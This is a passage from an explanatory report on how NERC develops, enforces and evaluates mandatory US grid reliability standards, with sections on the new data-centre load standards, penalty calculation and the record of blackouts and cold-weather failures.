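However, a deadline binds only NERC, and companies can still vote no. In 2010 FERC objected that an industry ballot could defeat one of its orders. NERC then added a special procedure, now Section 321 of its rules. If the ballots fail to approve a standard that FERC has ordered, NERC's board can call a public technical conference and require another vote on a revised draft. At that vote, 60% support is enough for the board to consider adopting the standard. If support is below 60%, the board can have a draft prepared and filed without the industry's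 approval.

The board first used Section 321 in August 2024. In October 2023 FERC had issued Order No. 901, which required several sets of standards for inverter-based resources, meaning solar plants, wind farms and batteries that connect to the grid through power electronics. The most disputed standard covered ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance in voltage or frequency. Drafts had repeatedly failed to win two-thirds approval, and NERC had to file the standard by 4 November 2024.

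NERC held the conference in September, and the revised draft passed the next ballot with more than two-thirds in favour. The board adopted it in October, and NERC filed it on the last permitted day. The board never had to use the 60% threshold or overrule the industry. The threat may have encouraged companies to settle, but the drafters had also changed the text, so it is impossible to tell from the vote alone which mattered more.

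FERC approved the standard in July 2025. It also told NERC to clarify what evidence owners of older plants could use to show that their hardware could not comply, according to NERC's *FERC Orders/Rules 2025* (2025). The revised version won 88.12% of the vote in July 2026, according to the *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026) from the New York State Reliability Council, which voted against it. It passed its final ballot on 7 August, according to Henry's *August 2026 NERC Update* (2026).

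### Three cases compared

The table starts each case from FERC's order.

| Standard | FERC order | Filed with FERC | FERC approval | In force | Order to filing | Order to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | 7 March 2014 | 23 May 2014 | 20 November 2014 | 1 October 2015 | 11 weeks | 19 months |
| Inverter ride-through | 19 October 2023 | 4 November 2024 | 24 July 2025 | 1 October 2026 | 12½ months | 35 months |
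| Computational loads, first phase | 16 July 2026 | November 2026 | Awaited in early December 2026 | Not yet | About 4 months | Not yet known |

Even the fastest of these standards took more than a year and a half to become enforceable. NERC needed only 77 days. FERC's review and the implementation period took up the rest, so a quicker ballot would have saved little time.

The inverter row covers only one standard from a longer programme. Order No. 901 set staggered deadlines, and FERC did not approve a later group of standards, on data and computer models of the grid, until February 2026. The third row understates how long NERC took, because NERC had begun that project in March, four months before the order.

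FERC's deadlines seem to explain much of why NERC writes some standards faster than others. FERC set a filing deadline when it ordered the first physical security standard. In 2022 it asked for a review of that standard but did not order a new one, so the revision had no deadline, and it went through four ballots. The revision was also more technical than the original, which may explain some of the delay.

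### The reform of 2026

NERC considered its own standards process too slow. In February 2025 its board set up a task force to redesign the process, and a year later the board accepted the task force's recommendations. Mitchell, writing for one of the Regional Entities in *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase*, says the existing process can struggle to keep pace with new risks.

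Under the draft rules, a technical committee would review requests twice a year and set priorities before drafting begins. A new subcommittee would replace the Standards Committee. Drafters now learn what the industry objects to from failed ballots. Under the new process, they would collect comments early and hold a ballot at the end to confirm that the industry agrees. NERC is also exploring whether an AI tool could write the first draft of a standard.

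NERC would reduce the number of segments by merging generators with marketers and large customers with small ones. It would also turn the government segment into a broader public-interest group. If the weighting rule stayed the same and everyone voted as in the example above, support would rise from 68.4% to 73.3%, because generators and marketers, who opposed the standard, would share a weight of 1 instead of having 1 each. Merging segments can therefore change which standards pass even if everyone votes the same way.

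Curry reports in *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* that some utilities fear NERC will produce standards faster and then have to correct them. They also expect shorter review periods and less individual participation. Curry writes that a body of around 24 members would replace the large ballot pools. That is hard to reconcile with the draft NERC described in June, which keeps the wider body of voters and reorganises its segments.

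None of this had changed the formal steps by summer 2026. NERC planned to submit the new rules to its board in spring 2027, and they would then need FERC's approval. Until then, the current manual applies, and NERC may test only ideas that do not conflict with it.

The changes already in force date from 2023. *FERC Approves NERC Standards Process Changes* (Mann, 2023) reports that FERC approved them that November. They allow drafters to skip some final ballots. *FERC Approves Potential Reduction of Stakeholder Input in Reliability Standard Development* (Morgan Lewis, 2023) describes how NERC also dropped its commitment to keep its accreditation from the American National Standards Institute, which it expected to lose under the new procedures.

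### The computational load standards

The most recent use of the process concerns data centres. Many of them protect their computers by switching to backup power when the grid's voltage dips. If several large sites do this at once, the grid suddenly has more supply than demand, and its voltage and frequency rise. NERC has studied many such events since 2022, and grid planners' models had not predicted them.

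Before NERC could tell the data centres to behave differently, it had to add a new category to its registry. Its standards had applied to companies that plan and run the grid, and treated customers' demand as something those companies must plan for. National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) suggests that FERC may never before have considered regulating a class of electricity consumers in this way. NERC did not need a new act of Congress, because the law already covers "users" of the bulk power system.

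On 1 April 2026 NERC proposed a category called the "Computational Load Entity". It would have covered sites with at least 20 megawatts of demand, a connection at 60,000 volts or more, and over 1 megawatt of computing equipment, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*. NERC published the authorization request for the standards the same day. The Standards Committee later approved a final version and authorized drafting, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026).

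The industry votes on standards, but NERC's board and FERC set the criteria for who must register, after public comment. Data-centre companies could therefore argue about the registration threshold but not vote it down.

On 4 May, before either process had finished, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, which it rarely does, urging seven immediate actions such as better computer models and monitoring of large computing sites. The alert went to transmission companies, grid planners and Reliability Coordinators, who had until 3 August to report what they had done. Data centres were not yet on the registry, so NERC could not send them the alert as registered entities. NERC also set up an advisory group that included companies the new rules would cover, partly to test its reform.

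NERC told FERC in March that it intended to file the first standards by the end of the year. On 16 July, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) made that deadline mandatory because the commissioners wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". The order required NERC to file the standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for a second phase by 1 March 2027. FERC also expected the registry changes by the end of 2026.

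Six days later, about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre demand disappeared from the system of Dominion, a Virginia utility, after a line fault. That is roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, a presentation for the Texas grid operator ERCOT, notes that the grid's equipment cleared the fault as expected; the disturbance came from how the data centres reacted.

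NERC published its draft standards in August. By then it had raised the registration threshold to 50 megawatts, connected at 100,000 volts or more, which leaves out many smaller sites. Meier describes three new standards:

- CLO-001 requires grid planners to study a large site before it connects or changes significantly, and requires its owner to supply data for computer models of the grid.
- CLO-002 requires sites to share operating data, keep a line of communication with grid operators and follow their instructions.
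- CLO-003 requires equipment that records disturbances, and a process for setting the site's protective devices so that they work with the grid's.

The drafters borrowed much of this from existing standards and left out technical details that were still changing. They also postponed ride-through, the subject that had stalled the inverter standard in 2024. These choices made it easier to meet the deadline, but none of the three standards sets a minimum voltage dip that a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting. The standards would help grid operators foresee an event like the one in Virginia and investigate it afterwards, but would do less to prevent it. A request for ride-through rules was already being prepared in August.

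NERC allowed 30 days for comment on its standards for data centers and crypto loads, and held the first ballots from 9 to 18 September. The standards had passed their final ballot by 15 October, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*. Walton (2026) reported the same day, in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, that the standards still applied to loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100,000 volts or more, and that they needed approval from the board and FERC.

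NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, ahead of the deadline (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM, the grid operator whose region includes Dominion, filed its own ride-through provisions with FERC that month rather than wait for a national standard, citing the July event (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*). In early December 2026, NERC's proposal was pending at FERC and the new standards were not yet binding. If FERC approves them, companies will still have an implementation period, which Meier expected to begin in 2027.

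### What these standards do not cover

The computational load standards govern data centres as electrical loads and do not cover what AI systems do. The authorization request defines computational load as "power demand from information technology equipment", so a site that trains AI models has the same duties as one that mines cryptocurrency, if both exceed the threshold.

Owners would have to tell grid planners how they expect to use their computers, because different kinds of computing can make demand rise and fall in different ways. A grid operator could order a site to reduce its demand, but the standards would give it no authority to test a model or limit the model's actions. An AI system that sends instructions to power plants could run on a few servers that use far less than 50 megawatts, and the standards would not apply to those servers.

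## How are the standards audited and enforced?

NERC delegates most enforcement to six Regional Entities, each responsible for a different part of the grid. Their staff audit companies, assess breaches and negotiate penalties, while NERC checks their work and FERC oversees both. Companies report most breaches themselves. If a breach posed little risk and the company fixes it, the Regional Entity usually closes the case without a penalty.

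### Registration by function

The standards a company must follow depend on what it does on the grid. NERC registers each company for one or more functions, such as owning transmission lines, operating generators or balancing supply and demand in an area. A utility with both lines and power plants must follow the standards for both, while the owner of a single wind farm must follow only those for generators. The Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), a Regional Entity covering all or part of 16 states and two Canadian provinces, oversees more than 260 companies registered for a total of 638 functions, according to MRO's *2025 Annual Report*.

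In the western United States, 365 of the 480 registered companies owned generators in February 2026, and only two were Reliability Coordinators. WECC, the western Regional Entity, predicted in its *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) that about 150 more generator owners would be added by May, as NERC extended registration to smaller solar, wind and battery plants. WECC therefore has to monitor many more companies, most of which could do little damage on their own.

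### How breaches come to light

Regional Entities must audit Reliability Coordinators, transmission operators and the organisations that balance supply and demand at least once every three years. The interval for other companies depends on risk. Auditors examine records and equipment settings, interview staff and ask for evidence that the company met each requirement throughout the audit period.

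In the early years, auditors checked every company with the same functions against the same list of standards, whatever its size. They now choose which standards to check according to the risk a company poses and, in some cases, the quality of its internal controls. NERC and the Regional Entities also publish a yearly plan of shared priorities. Texas RE's *2026 CMEP IP* describes how they draw up the plan from analyses of grid events, reliability assessments and committee reports.

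Between audits, a Regional Entity can spot-check a few requirements or ask a company to certify that it has complied. It can also open an investigation after a complaint or a power failure. FERC staff also run some audits. In their cybersecurity audits for fiscal year 2025, they found that most of the procedures they examined met the standards but some possible violations and security risks remained, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*.

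When a company discovers its own breach, it can send the Regional Entity a self-report. The report must include a risk assessment, which affects how the Regional Entity closes the case and the size of any fine. *RF Risk Assessment Guidelines* (2024), published by ReliabilityFirst, a Regional Entity, gives the basic formula for risk as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its potential size. The company therefore writes the first assessment of a mistake it has an incentive to play down, and the Regional Entity's staff have to check it.

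Most reported violations are of cybersecurity standards. In 2025 five of these standards accounted for more than 800 violations, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). The most frequently reported standard on operations and planning, which covers maintenance of protective relays and related equipment, accounted for 89. WECC points out that the number of self-reports also depends on how good companies' internal controls are and whether a standard has recently changed. A company that checks its systems every week will find more violations than one that checks them once a year, so these counts do not show that companies are worse at cybersecurity than at maintenance.

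### From a breach to a penalty

The company must correct the breach and take steps to prevent another one. In more serious cases it submits a mitigation plan with deadlines, and the Regional Entity verifies the work. The Regional Entity then chooses one of four ways to close the case.

| Procedure | Usual type of breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance exception | Minimal risk | None |
| Find, fix, track and report | Minimal risk, or some cases of moderate risk | None |
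| Spreadsheet notice of penalty | Mostly moderate risk | Often small, sometimes zero |
| Full notice of penalty | Serious risk, or a complex case | Usually a fine |

Companies that face a notice of penalty almost always settle. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, by two FERC lawyers, reports that NERC published 1,025 violations in spreadsheet notices between 2011 and 2020, and that all but 44 had settlement agreements. A company that disputes a violation can ask for a hearing and appeal within NERC before turning to FERC and the courts.

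FERC originally planned to receive settlements only for information, but in 2008 it decided to review them like any other penalty. NERC sends FERC a batch of notices each month, and FERC usually announces that it will not review them further. By 2025 it had re-examined all the evidence in only one proceeding, where it upheld a $52,000 fine. The Regional Entity's decision is therefore nearly always final in practice, although FERC could overturn it.

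### How NERC calculates a penalty

Each requirement has a violation risk factor of lower, medium or high. According to NERC's *Violation Risk Factors*, a high factor means breaking the requirement could directly cause or contribute to instability, separation or a cascade of failures. A medium factor means breaking it could affect the grid or operators' control of the grid but would be unlikely to start a cascade. Requirements with a lower factor are mainly administrative. A separate severity level, from lower to severe, measures how far the company fell short of the requirement.

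NERC's Sanction Guidelines combine the two ratings in a table of base penalties. This version uses the original ceiling of $1 million.

| Risk factor | Lower severity | Moderate severity | High severity | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | $1,000–3,000 | $2,000–7,500 | $3,000–15,000 | $5,000–25,000 |
| Medium | $2,000–30,000 | $4,000–100,000 | $6,000–200,000 | $10,000–335,000 |
| High | $4,000–125,000 | $8,000–300,000 | $12,000–625,000 | $20,000–1,000,000 |

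Suppose a utility with 100 transmission lines has overstated how much power 12 of them can safely carry, because its staff recorded the wrong equipment. The error lasts 200 days. The requirement it violated has a medium risk factor, and errors on more than 10% and up to 15% of the lines count as high severity. NERC's penalty table gives a range of $6,000 to $200,000 for that combination.

The Regional Entity chooses a starting amount within that range, considering how long the breach lasted and how soon it could have caused harm. To use invented figures, it might start at $120,000, add $24,000 because the utility made a similar mistake four years earlier, and subtract $48,000 because the utility reported the error, cooperated and admitted the violation, for a final penalty of $96,000. The guidelines list factors that raise or lower a penalty, including concealment and the quality of a company's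 compliance programme, but leave much of the arithmetic to judgment.

Two cases over equipment ratings show how Regional Entities use these factors. Orange and Rockland, a New York utility, paid $102,000. *Orange and Rockland Utilities, Inc. (ORU) Assessed a Penalty of $102,000*, a summary by the compliance consultancy Certrec, reports that the Regional Entity found no relevant earlier violations and gave the utility credit for admitting its breach. In a case from the Southeast, also summarised by Certrec, the Regional Entity raised the penalty over one earlier failure but disregarded another because it had a different cause.

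The way staff count days can affect the penalty more than any of these adjustments. If staff treated each of the 200 days in the example as a separate violation, the range in the table would rise to between $1.2 million and $40 million. The guidelines allow them to count differently when a daily penalty does not suit the requirement.

The legal maximum is higher still. FERC originally set it at $1 million per violation per day and has since raised it with inflation, most recently in January 2025, from $1,544,521 to $1,584,648. That would allow a fine of about $317 million for a violation lasting 200 days. The 2025 maximum still applied in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*. OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains that a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the October 2025 price data needed for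 the next increase.

A violation risk factor describes the requirement in general, so it is the same for every company. The risk from a particular breach may be much smaller. If the 12 lines in the example had never come near their true limits and the utility had corrected the error quickly, the Regional Entity might have judged the risk minimal and imposed no penalty.

### From every breach to the most dangerous ones

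When the standards first became binding, FERC wanted to know about every violation and rejected suggestions that companies report only important ones. At that time, even a minimal-risk breach with no fine produced a settlement agreement, documents restating that agreement, the original evidence, a mitigation plan and certificates showing that the company had carried out the plan.

Companies reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008, and NERC and the Regional Entities soon fell behind. In October 2009 NERC filed 564 penalties against 140 companies in a single document. It had set 541 of the penalties at zero, and the other 23 totaled $91,000. FERC accepted the filing and told NERC that the record of a case should be proportional to its importance. The following year it compared minor violations to parking and speeding tickets.

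NERC introduced the "find, fix, track and report" procedure in 2011 for minimal-risk problems that companies had already corrected. It replaced the file of legal documents with a short spreadsheet entry. In 2013 FERC allowed the procedure for some moderate-risk cases too. Compliance exceptions and self-logging followed in 2015. Self-logging lets a company with approved internal controls keep a list of minimal-risk breaches instead of reporting each one.

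FERC supported reducing paperwork but repeatedly refused to give up its oversight of individual cases. In 2015 it made NERC publish compliance exceptions, which NERC had wanted to keep private. In 2017 it refused to let NERC use them for moderate-risk breaches. In 2022 it rejected a plan to replace monthly reports of compliance exceptions with periodic samples, saying this would remove much of NERC's enforcement from FERC's review. It also rejected a plan to end the fixed interval between audits of the companies with the most control over the grid.

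Regional Entities now close many cases without a fine. NAES, a power plant services company, quotes NERC figures of 888 compliance exceptions and 173 "find, fix, track and report" cases for October 2022 to September 2023. That total of 1,061 is slightly more than the number of violations NERC published in spreadsheet notices of penalty in the decade to 2020. The comparison is rough because the older figure leaves out full notices and confidential cybersecurity cases, but fines are no longer the normal response to a breach.

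NERC and FERC staff examined 62 of the 1,061 cases and found that the Regional Entities had handled all of them correctly and that the companies had fixed the problems. RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Praise Low-Risk Violation Handling* (2025) quotes NERC as saying, of a later review, that the two programmes "are meeting the commission's expectations". The samples are good evidence that the Regional Entities followed the rules for closing minor cases, but they don't measure how many breaches companies never found or reported.

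The new procedures have also reduced delays. RTO Insider reports that NERC's backlog fell by nearly half in 2025. MRO says a pilot scheme for minimal-risk cases has shortened processing times so much that MRO merged its enforcement and risk departments in January 2026.

NERC also sometimes relaxes enforcement when a standard is new. In late 2024 it proposed an "abeyance period" for selected standards, during which companies could share early difficulties without fear of a violation. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026) describes another exception, in which constraints across the industry led NERC to issue guidance for staff on using discretion when plants fail to meet the design requirements of the inverter ride-through standard. A company may thus have a legal duty to meet a standard before it faces much risk of a penalty.

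### Florida, February 2008

The first major test of the new powers came eight months after the standards became binding. On 26 February 2008, an engineer for Florida Power and Light (FPL) was looking for a fault in a switch at the Flagami substation near Miami. He disabled both the main and backup protection for the equipment. When a short circuit occurred, the substation's relays could not clear it, and equipment further away took about 1.7 seconds to do so, far longer than normal.

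The drop in voltage disconnected 22 transmission lines and about 4,300 megawatts of generation, including two nuclear reactors. Customers lost about 3,650 megawatts of supply. The failure began with one person's decision at one substation and stayed within Florida.

FERC's enforcement staff and NERC investigated together, and in October 2009 FERC approved a $25 million settlement. FPL paid $10 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to NERC, and had to spend $5 million on improving reliability. It neither admitted nor denied breaking the standards. FERC used its own power to enforce the standards instead of waiting for the Regional Entity to propose a penalty, so the case is weak evidence of how severe the ordinary process would have been.

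### The 2019 cybersecurity settlement

In January 2019, NERC reached a $10 million settlement with a group of related companies over 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards, none of which involved a blackout. In its notice of penalty, NERC rated 13 of the violations a serious risk, 62 moderate and 52 minimal, and concluded that together they posed a serious risk to the grid. It blamed weak involvement by management and poor coordination between departments, among other causes. The companies agreed to pay the penalty and reorganise their security programme.

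The fine averages about $79,000 per violation, which is unremarkable next to the table of base penalties. The case was unusual because of the number of violations and what they revealed about how the companies were run. A Regional Entity that looked at each of the 52 minimal-risk violations separately might have closed them all as compliance exceptions. FERC's insistence on a record of every violation lets staff look through a company's minor violations for a common cause.

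NERC did not name the companies, saying the details could help an attacker. Reporters identified the main company as Duke Energy, one of the largest US utilities, but NERC did not confirm it. Since 2020, FERC and NERC have kept notices of cybersecurity penalties confidential altogether. As a result, enforcement is hardest for outsiders to judge in cybersecurity, the area where companies report the most violations.

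### Are the penalties large enough to deter?

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven US systems for enforcing security standards and describes the purpose of such systems as changing how companies weigh the costs and benefits of protection. NERC's fines change that calculation very little for a large utility.

FPL's $25 million fine was about 0.2% of its 2009 revenue of roughly $11.5 billion. If Duke was the company in the 2019 case, it paid about 0.04% of its annual revenue. Fines in ordinary cases are much smaller. RTO Insider's *PRC-023-6* (2026) reports that Georgia Power agreed to pay $175,000 for violating reliability standards, which is less than 0.002% of the more than $11 billion it earns a year.

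Revenue is an imperfect yardstick for fines, because a manager cares whether a breach saves more than it is likely to cost. Skipping a $20,000 inspection makes little sense if the probable fine is $100,000. But a company could save tens of millions of dollars by putting off a new control system. A $100,000 fine would hardly affect that decision, so regulators would have to use much more of their legal power to change it. NERC's guidelines tell staff to ensure that a company does not profit from a violation, which helps if staff can estimate what the company saved.

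Besides paying the fine, a company that violates a standard has to correct the problem, spend staff time on the case and expect closer attention at its next audit. State regulators may refuse to let a shareholder-owned utility recover a fine through customers' rates. These consequences may influence managers more than the fine, although confidentiality removes much of the public embarrassment in cybersecurity cases. A city-owned utility or a cooperative has no outside shareholders, so its customers ultimately pay the fine. NERC and the Regional Entities use the penalties they collect to reduce the fees that fund them.

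Federal utilities do not face fines. In 2014 a federal appeals court rejected a $19,500 penalty against the Southwestern Power Administration, an agency that sells power from federal dams, because Congress had not clearly given up the federal government's immunity from such penalties when it passed section 215. The agency must still comply with the standards, and NERC and FERC can order it to correct violations. The same immunity covers the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs most of the high-voltage lines in the Pacific Northwest. Enforcement against these agencies depends on audits, orders and the willingness of public officials to follow the law.

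Higher fines could discourage self-reporting, which is how Regional Entities learn about most breaches. A company that expected a ruinous penalty would have more reason to hide a mistake or avoid looking for one. Small penalties, with credit for self-reporting, give regulators more information but put less pressure on companies that can tolerate a breach. Regulators can limit the problem by reserving very large fines for concealment, so that companies that report their mistakes have little reason to fear such fines.

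### Reliability and paperwork

Companies have long complained that they spend too much time proving compliance and too little on running the grid safely. The first years of enforcement supported this complaint, since a trivial breach required almost as many documents as a dangerous one. In 2011 a NERC committee accepted part of the criticism and recommended a risk-based approach so that companies could "focus more on reliability and less on administrative aspects".

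Records can also be falsely reassuring. An auditor can confirm that a utility has a written procedure for restarting its alarm software and that every operator has signed it. That doesn't guarantee that technicians will check with the control room after a restart, which FirstEnergy's technicians did not do in 2003.

Regulators cannot watch thousands of companies in real time, so they need records to tell whether a utility inspected its relays or trained its staff. In 2010 FERC told NERC that documentation was necessary to show compliance in a way that could be audited, and that it might also help companies focus on the performance a standard requires. Under risk-based enforcement, companies still keep these records, but regulators spend less time processing them when a violation poses little risk.

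The approach depends heavily on the judgment of Regional Entity staff, who decide which breaches are minor. FERC has worried since 2012 that the regions would make these decisions differently. In 2021 it found that NERC had failed to complete its audits of the Regional Entities, the main check on such differences. Two companies that made the same mistake may face different consequences if one region treats the breach as minimal and another as moderate.

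It is also unclear how much the shift has helped the grid. In 2014 FERC accepted that "find, fix, track and report" had made enforcement more efficient but said it was difficult to gauge the direct benefit to reliability. It has asked for better measurements several times since, most recently in a 2024 order. NERC's *ERO Assessment Compliance Filing* (2025) proposes a set of metrics in response, one of which tracks the time between identifying a risk to the grid and acting on it. That metric would not show whether the action reduced the risk.

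## Has the grid become more reliable under mandatory standards?

Since the standards became binding in 2007, fewer trees have grown into high-voltage lines and protective relays have malfunctioned less often. Power plants, however, have repeatedly failed in cold weather. In February 2021, grid operators in Texas and nearby states cut off about 23,400 megawatts of demand, the largest deliberate cut in US history. At the time, no binding standard required power plants to prepare for winter.

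### What would count as evidence

Measuring what the standards have achieved would require knowing how often the grid would have failed without them. In an early defence of the regime, *Restoring Faith in the Bulk-Power System*, McAllister and Dawson (2010) named the outages of 1965, 1977 and 2003 as the kind the standards were meant to prevent. They based their defence on the observation that no similar outage had yet happened when a company was in full compliance.

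That was after three years, and even a much longer period without a large blackout would prove little. There were three such blackouts in the 42 years before June 2007, or roughly one every 14 years. If the standards had changed nothing and blackouts had continued at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next 19 years would still be about one in four. "Full compliance" is also a generous condition, since investigators usually find some breach after a large blackout.

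There is almost no comparison group either, because the standards became binding across the mainland United States on the same day. Canada comes closest to providing one, since Québec's first mandatory standards took effect only in 2015, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 11*. One could in principle compare the province with the United States before and after that date. But Québec would be a poor proxy for the rest of the continent because it has its own interconnection and gets nearly all its power from dams.

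Most statistical work on US grid reliability uses utilities' records of power cuts to their customers. Those records mix failures of the bulk power system with the far more common failures of local lines. No econometric study seems to have separated the effect of the mandatory standards from the effects of other changes.

Utilities also replaced mechanical relays with digital ones and bought better monitoring software. Between 2014 and 2024, coal's share of the capacity available at peak demand fell from 28.5% to 16.9%, while solar's rose from 0.5% to 6.7%, according to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025). Some of these changes made the grid easier to run and others made it harder, so comparing reliability before and after 2007, when the standards became mandatory, cannot isolate their effect. Measures of what the standards specifically regulate are more informative.

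### Trees and relays

Trees started the 2003 blackout, so outages caused by trees offer the most direct test of the mandatory standards. NERC counts a "grow-in" when vegetation grows into a line and causes a sustained outage. Lines of 230,000 volts and above had seven grow-ins in 2004, 15 in 2005 and 15 again in 2007, the year the tree standard became binding. NERC's *Vegetation-Related Transmission Outage Report* (2009) shows 11 in 2008 and three in the first nine months of 2009. Most grow-ins happen between July and September, and the number for those months fell from five in 2008 to none in 2009.

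The timing is consistent with the threat of penalties having had an effect, though the numbers are small and utilities had already received a strong warning in 2003. FERC later approved a stricter version of the standard. Under FERC's *Revisions to Reliability Standard for Transmission Vegetation Management* (2013), a utility breaks the rule if it lets vegetation come too close to a line, even if no outage follows. It must also inspect every covered line each year and finish all the clearing work in its annual plan.

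Utilities have largely dealt with the hazard the standard covers, but it does not cover trees that fall from outside the strip of land a utility controls. ReliabilityFirst's *Enforcement Explained* counts about 28 outages a year from such trees between 2020 and 2025.

Relay performance matters because relay settings spread the 2003 cascade. A relay misoperates when it fails to act as it should or acts when it should not. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* defines the misoperation rate as the number of misoperations divided by all operations of protection systems. The rate fell from 10.4% in 2014 to 9.5% in 2015 and 8.7% in 2016, according to T&D World's *NERC’s 2017 State of Reliability Reports Mixed Results* (2017). T&D World's *A Strong, Reliable Grid* gives 7.1% for 2017 but puts 2016 at 8.3%, so small differences between years may reflect revised data.

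By 2020 the misoperation rate was 6.4%, with 1,170 misoperations in 18,296 operations. In 2024 it was 5.6%, with 1,085 in 19,370, a drop of nearly half from ten years earlier. Relays operate more often when storms cause more faults, and extra correct operations lower the rate even if the number of mistakes stays the same. If relays had operated only as often in 2024 as in 2020, the rate would have been 5.9%, so fewer mistakes account for a little over half of the improvement since 2020. In the Northeast, misoperations rose from 132 to 191, which NERC attributes partly to flooding and to repeated faults in the same equipment.

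A binding standard requires companies to investigate misoperations and correct their causes, so it probably helped. But NERC also credits workshops, task forces and shared analysis. One type of relay function caused 11 misoperations that led to grid events in 2014 and six in 2015. Cauley (2020) explains that NERC could analyse the 2014 cases well because companies had reported them voluntarily. The old voluntary system also relied on such cooperation, and the data cannot show how much of it would have continued without the threat of enforcement.

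### The worst days

NERC combines each day's losses of customer load, generation and transmission into a severity risk index. A day that scores below 5 generally has little effect on the bulk power system. The daily scores totaled 477.9 in 2020, 536.6 in 2021, 519.3 in 2022, 471.7 in 2023 and 493.0 in 2024, with no clear trend.

Only five days in those five years scored above 5, and four of them fell during two winter storms. The worst was 15 February 2021, at 26.09, and the second worst was the next day, at 13.03. The two days of the December 2022 storm scored 11.26 and 7.45. Grid operators cut off customers during energy emergencies for 71 hours in 2021 and 56.5 hours in 2022, but not at all in 2023 and for less than half an hour in 2024.

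By comparison, the grid performed well during Hurricane Helene in September 2024. The storm caused 431 automatic outages of transmission equipment, more than any other event since at least 2015, yet its worst day scored only 4.68. Utilities restored 95% of the equipment in under eight days. NERC calls today's transmission system "demonstrably more reliable and resilient", and the claim has some support. Utilities' spending on stronger structures and help from other companies' repair crews may explain part of the improvement.

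NERC's choice of dates can make a trend look better than it is. *State of Reliability Report* (Burgess, 2014) showed that the number of energy emergency alerts at the highest level fell from 41 in 2009 to seven in 2013. Grid operators declare these alerts when they are cutting off customers or may soon have to. But there were also seven in 2006, before the standards became binding, and 35 of the 41 in 2009 came from a single region.

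The newest *State of Reliability*, published in June 2026, covers 2025. American Public Power Association (2026) reports NERC's conclusion that the bulk power system remained reliable and that conventional power plants performed better in the hardest week of winter. Over the whole year, however, these plants' forced outage rate, which measures how much capacity is lost to breakdowns, reached 9.2%. According to Utility Dive (2026), the rate had rarely exceeded 8% before, and coal and combined-cycle gas plants accounted for most of the increase. Transmission has become more reliable, while part of the generating fleet has become less so.

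### The Southwest blackout of 2011

On 8 September 2011, a technician for Arizona Public Service skipped a step while switching equipment at a substation near Yuma, and at 15:27 a 500,000-volt line carrying power from Arizona towards San Diego tripped. San Diego lost power eleven minutes later. The blackout cut off about 2.7 million customers and 7,800 megawatts of demand in California, Arizona and the Mexican state of Baja California. Utilities restored power within about 12 hours.

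Under the N-1 criterion, by then part of the binding standards, the grid should have survived the loss of any one line. FERC and NERC investigated together and found that it could not do so that afternoon. The power from the lost line moved onto the smaller network of the Imperial Irrigation District, a public utility east of San Diego, and overloaded two transformers. Their relays disconnected them in about 40 seconds. The district had set those relays so close to the transformers' emergency limits that its operators had no time to respond.

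The district's own software had already calculated that losing one of the transformers would overload the other, but its operators were not watching that display. Neighbouring utilities could not see enough of each other's equipment, and their studies often ignored lines below 100,000 volts, such as those in the district's 92,000-volt network. Near the end, an automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant separated San Diego from the grid to the north. None of the organisations involved had properly studied what would happen if it operated.

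Much of this had also happened in Ohio in 2003. In both blackouts, operators did not know that their grid was one failure away from trouble, neighbouring operators could see too little of each other's systems, and relays acted faster than people could respond. The main 2003 cause that did not recur was trees touching power lines. By the second blackout, the companies had been under binding rules for four years, with audits and the threat of fines.

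FERC's staff later alleged that six organisations had broken the standards, and FERC reached settlements with them. The blackout therefore mostly involved breaches of existing rules, although the neglect of lower-voltage lines also pointed to a weakness in how NERC defined the boundary of the grid. One of the six organisations was WECC, which was then both the region's Reliability Coordinator and the Regional Entity that enforced the standards there. WECC handed the coordinator's role to a separate company in 2014.

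A rule requiring operators to know the state of the grid is harder to audit than a rule on keeping trees away from power lines. An inspector can measure the distance from a branch to a line, but judging a grid study means working out what the engineers left out. A company's study can look complete until someone compares it with a neighbouring company's.

### Cold weather: ten years of warnings

Power plants contain water pipes, valves and sensors that can freeze unless the owner insulates or heats them. Many plants in the southern states are partly open to the air, which helps them shed heat in summer but exposes them to winter wind.

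In early February 2011 a cold spell disabled or reduced the output of 210 generating units in Texas. At the worst point about 14,700 megawatts was out of service, and ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, ordered demand cut by 4,000 megawatts. In a joint inquiry published that August, FERC and NERC noted that Texas regulators had recommended winter precautions after similar failures in 1989 and that many plant owners had not kept them up.

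NERC responded with a guideline on preparing plants for winter, which owners were free to ignore. FERC could have ordered NERC to write a standard but did not.

The next warning came on 17 January 2018, when cold weather hit the south-central states. Between 15 and 19 January, 183 generating units failed to start, shut down or lost output. Operators did not cut off any customers, but in part of the region they would have had to if they had lost one more large source of power. In July 2019 FERC and NERC staff recommended a mandatory standard. NERC was still drafting it when the next severe cold arrived.

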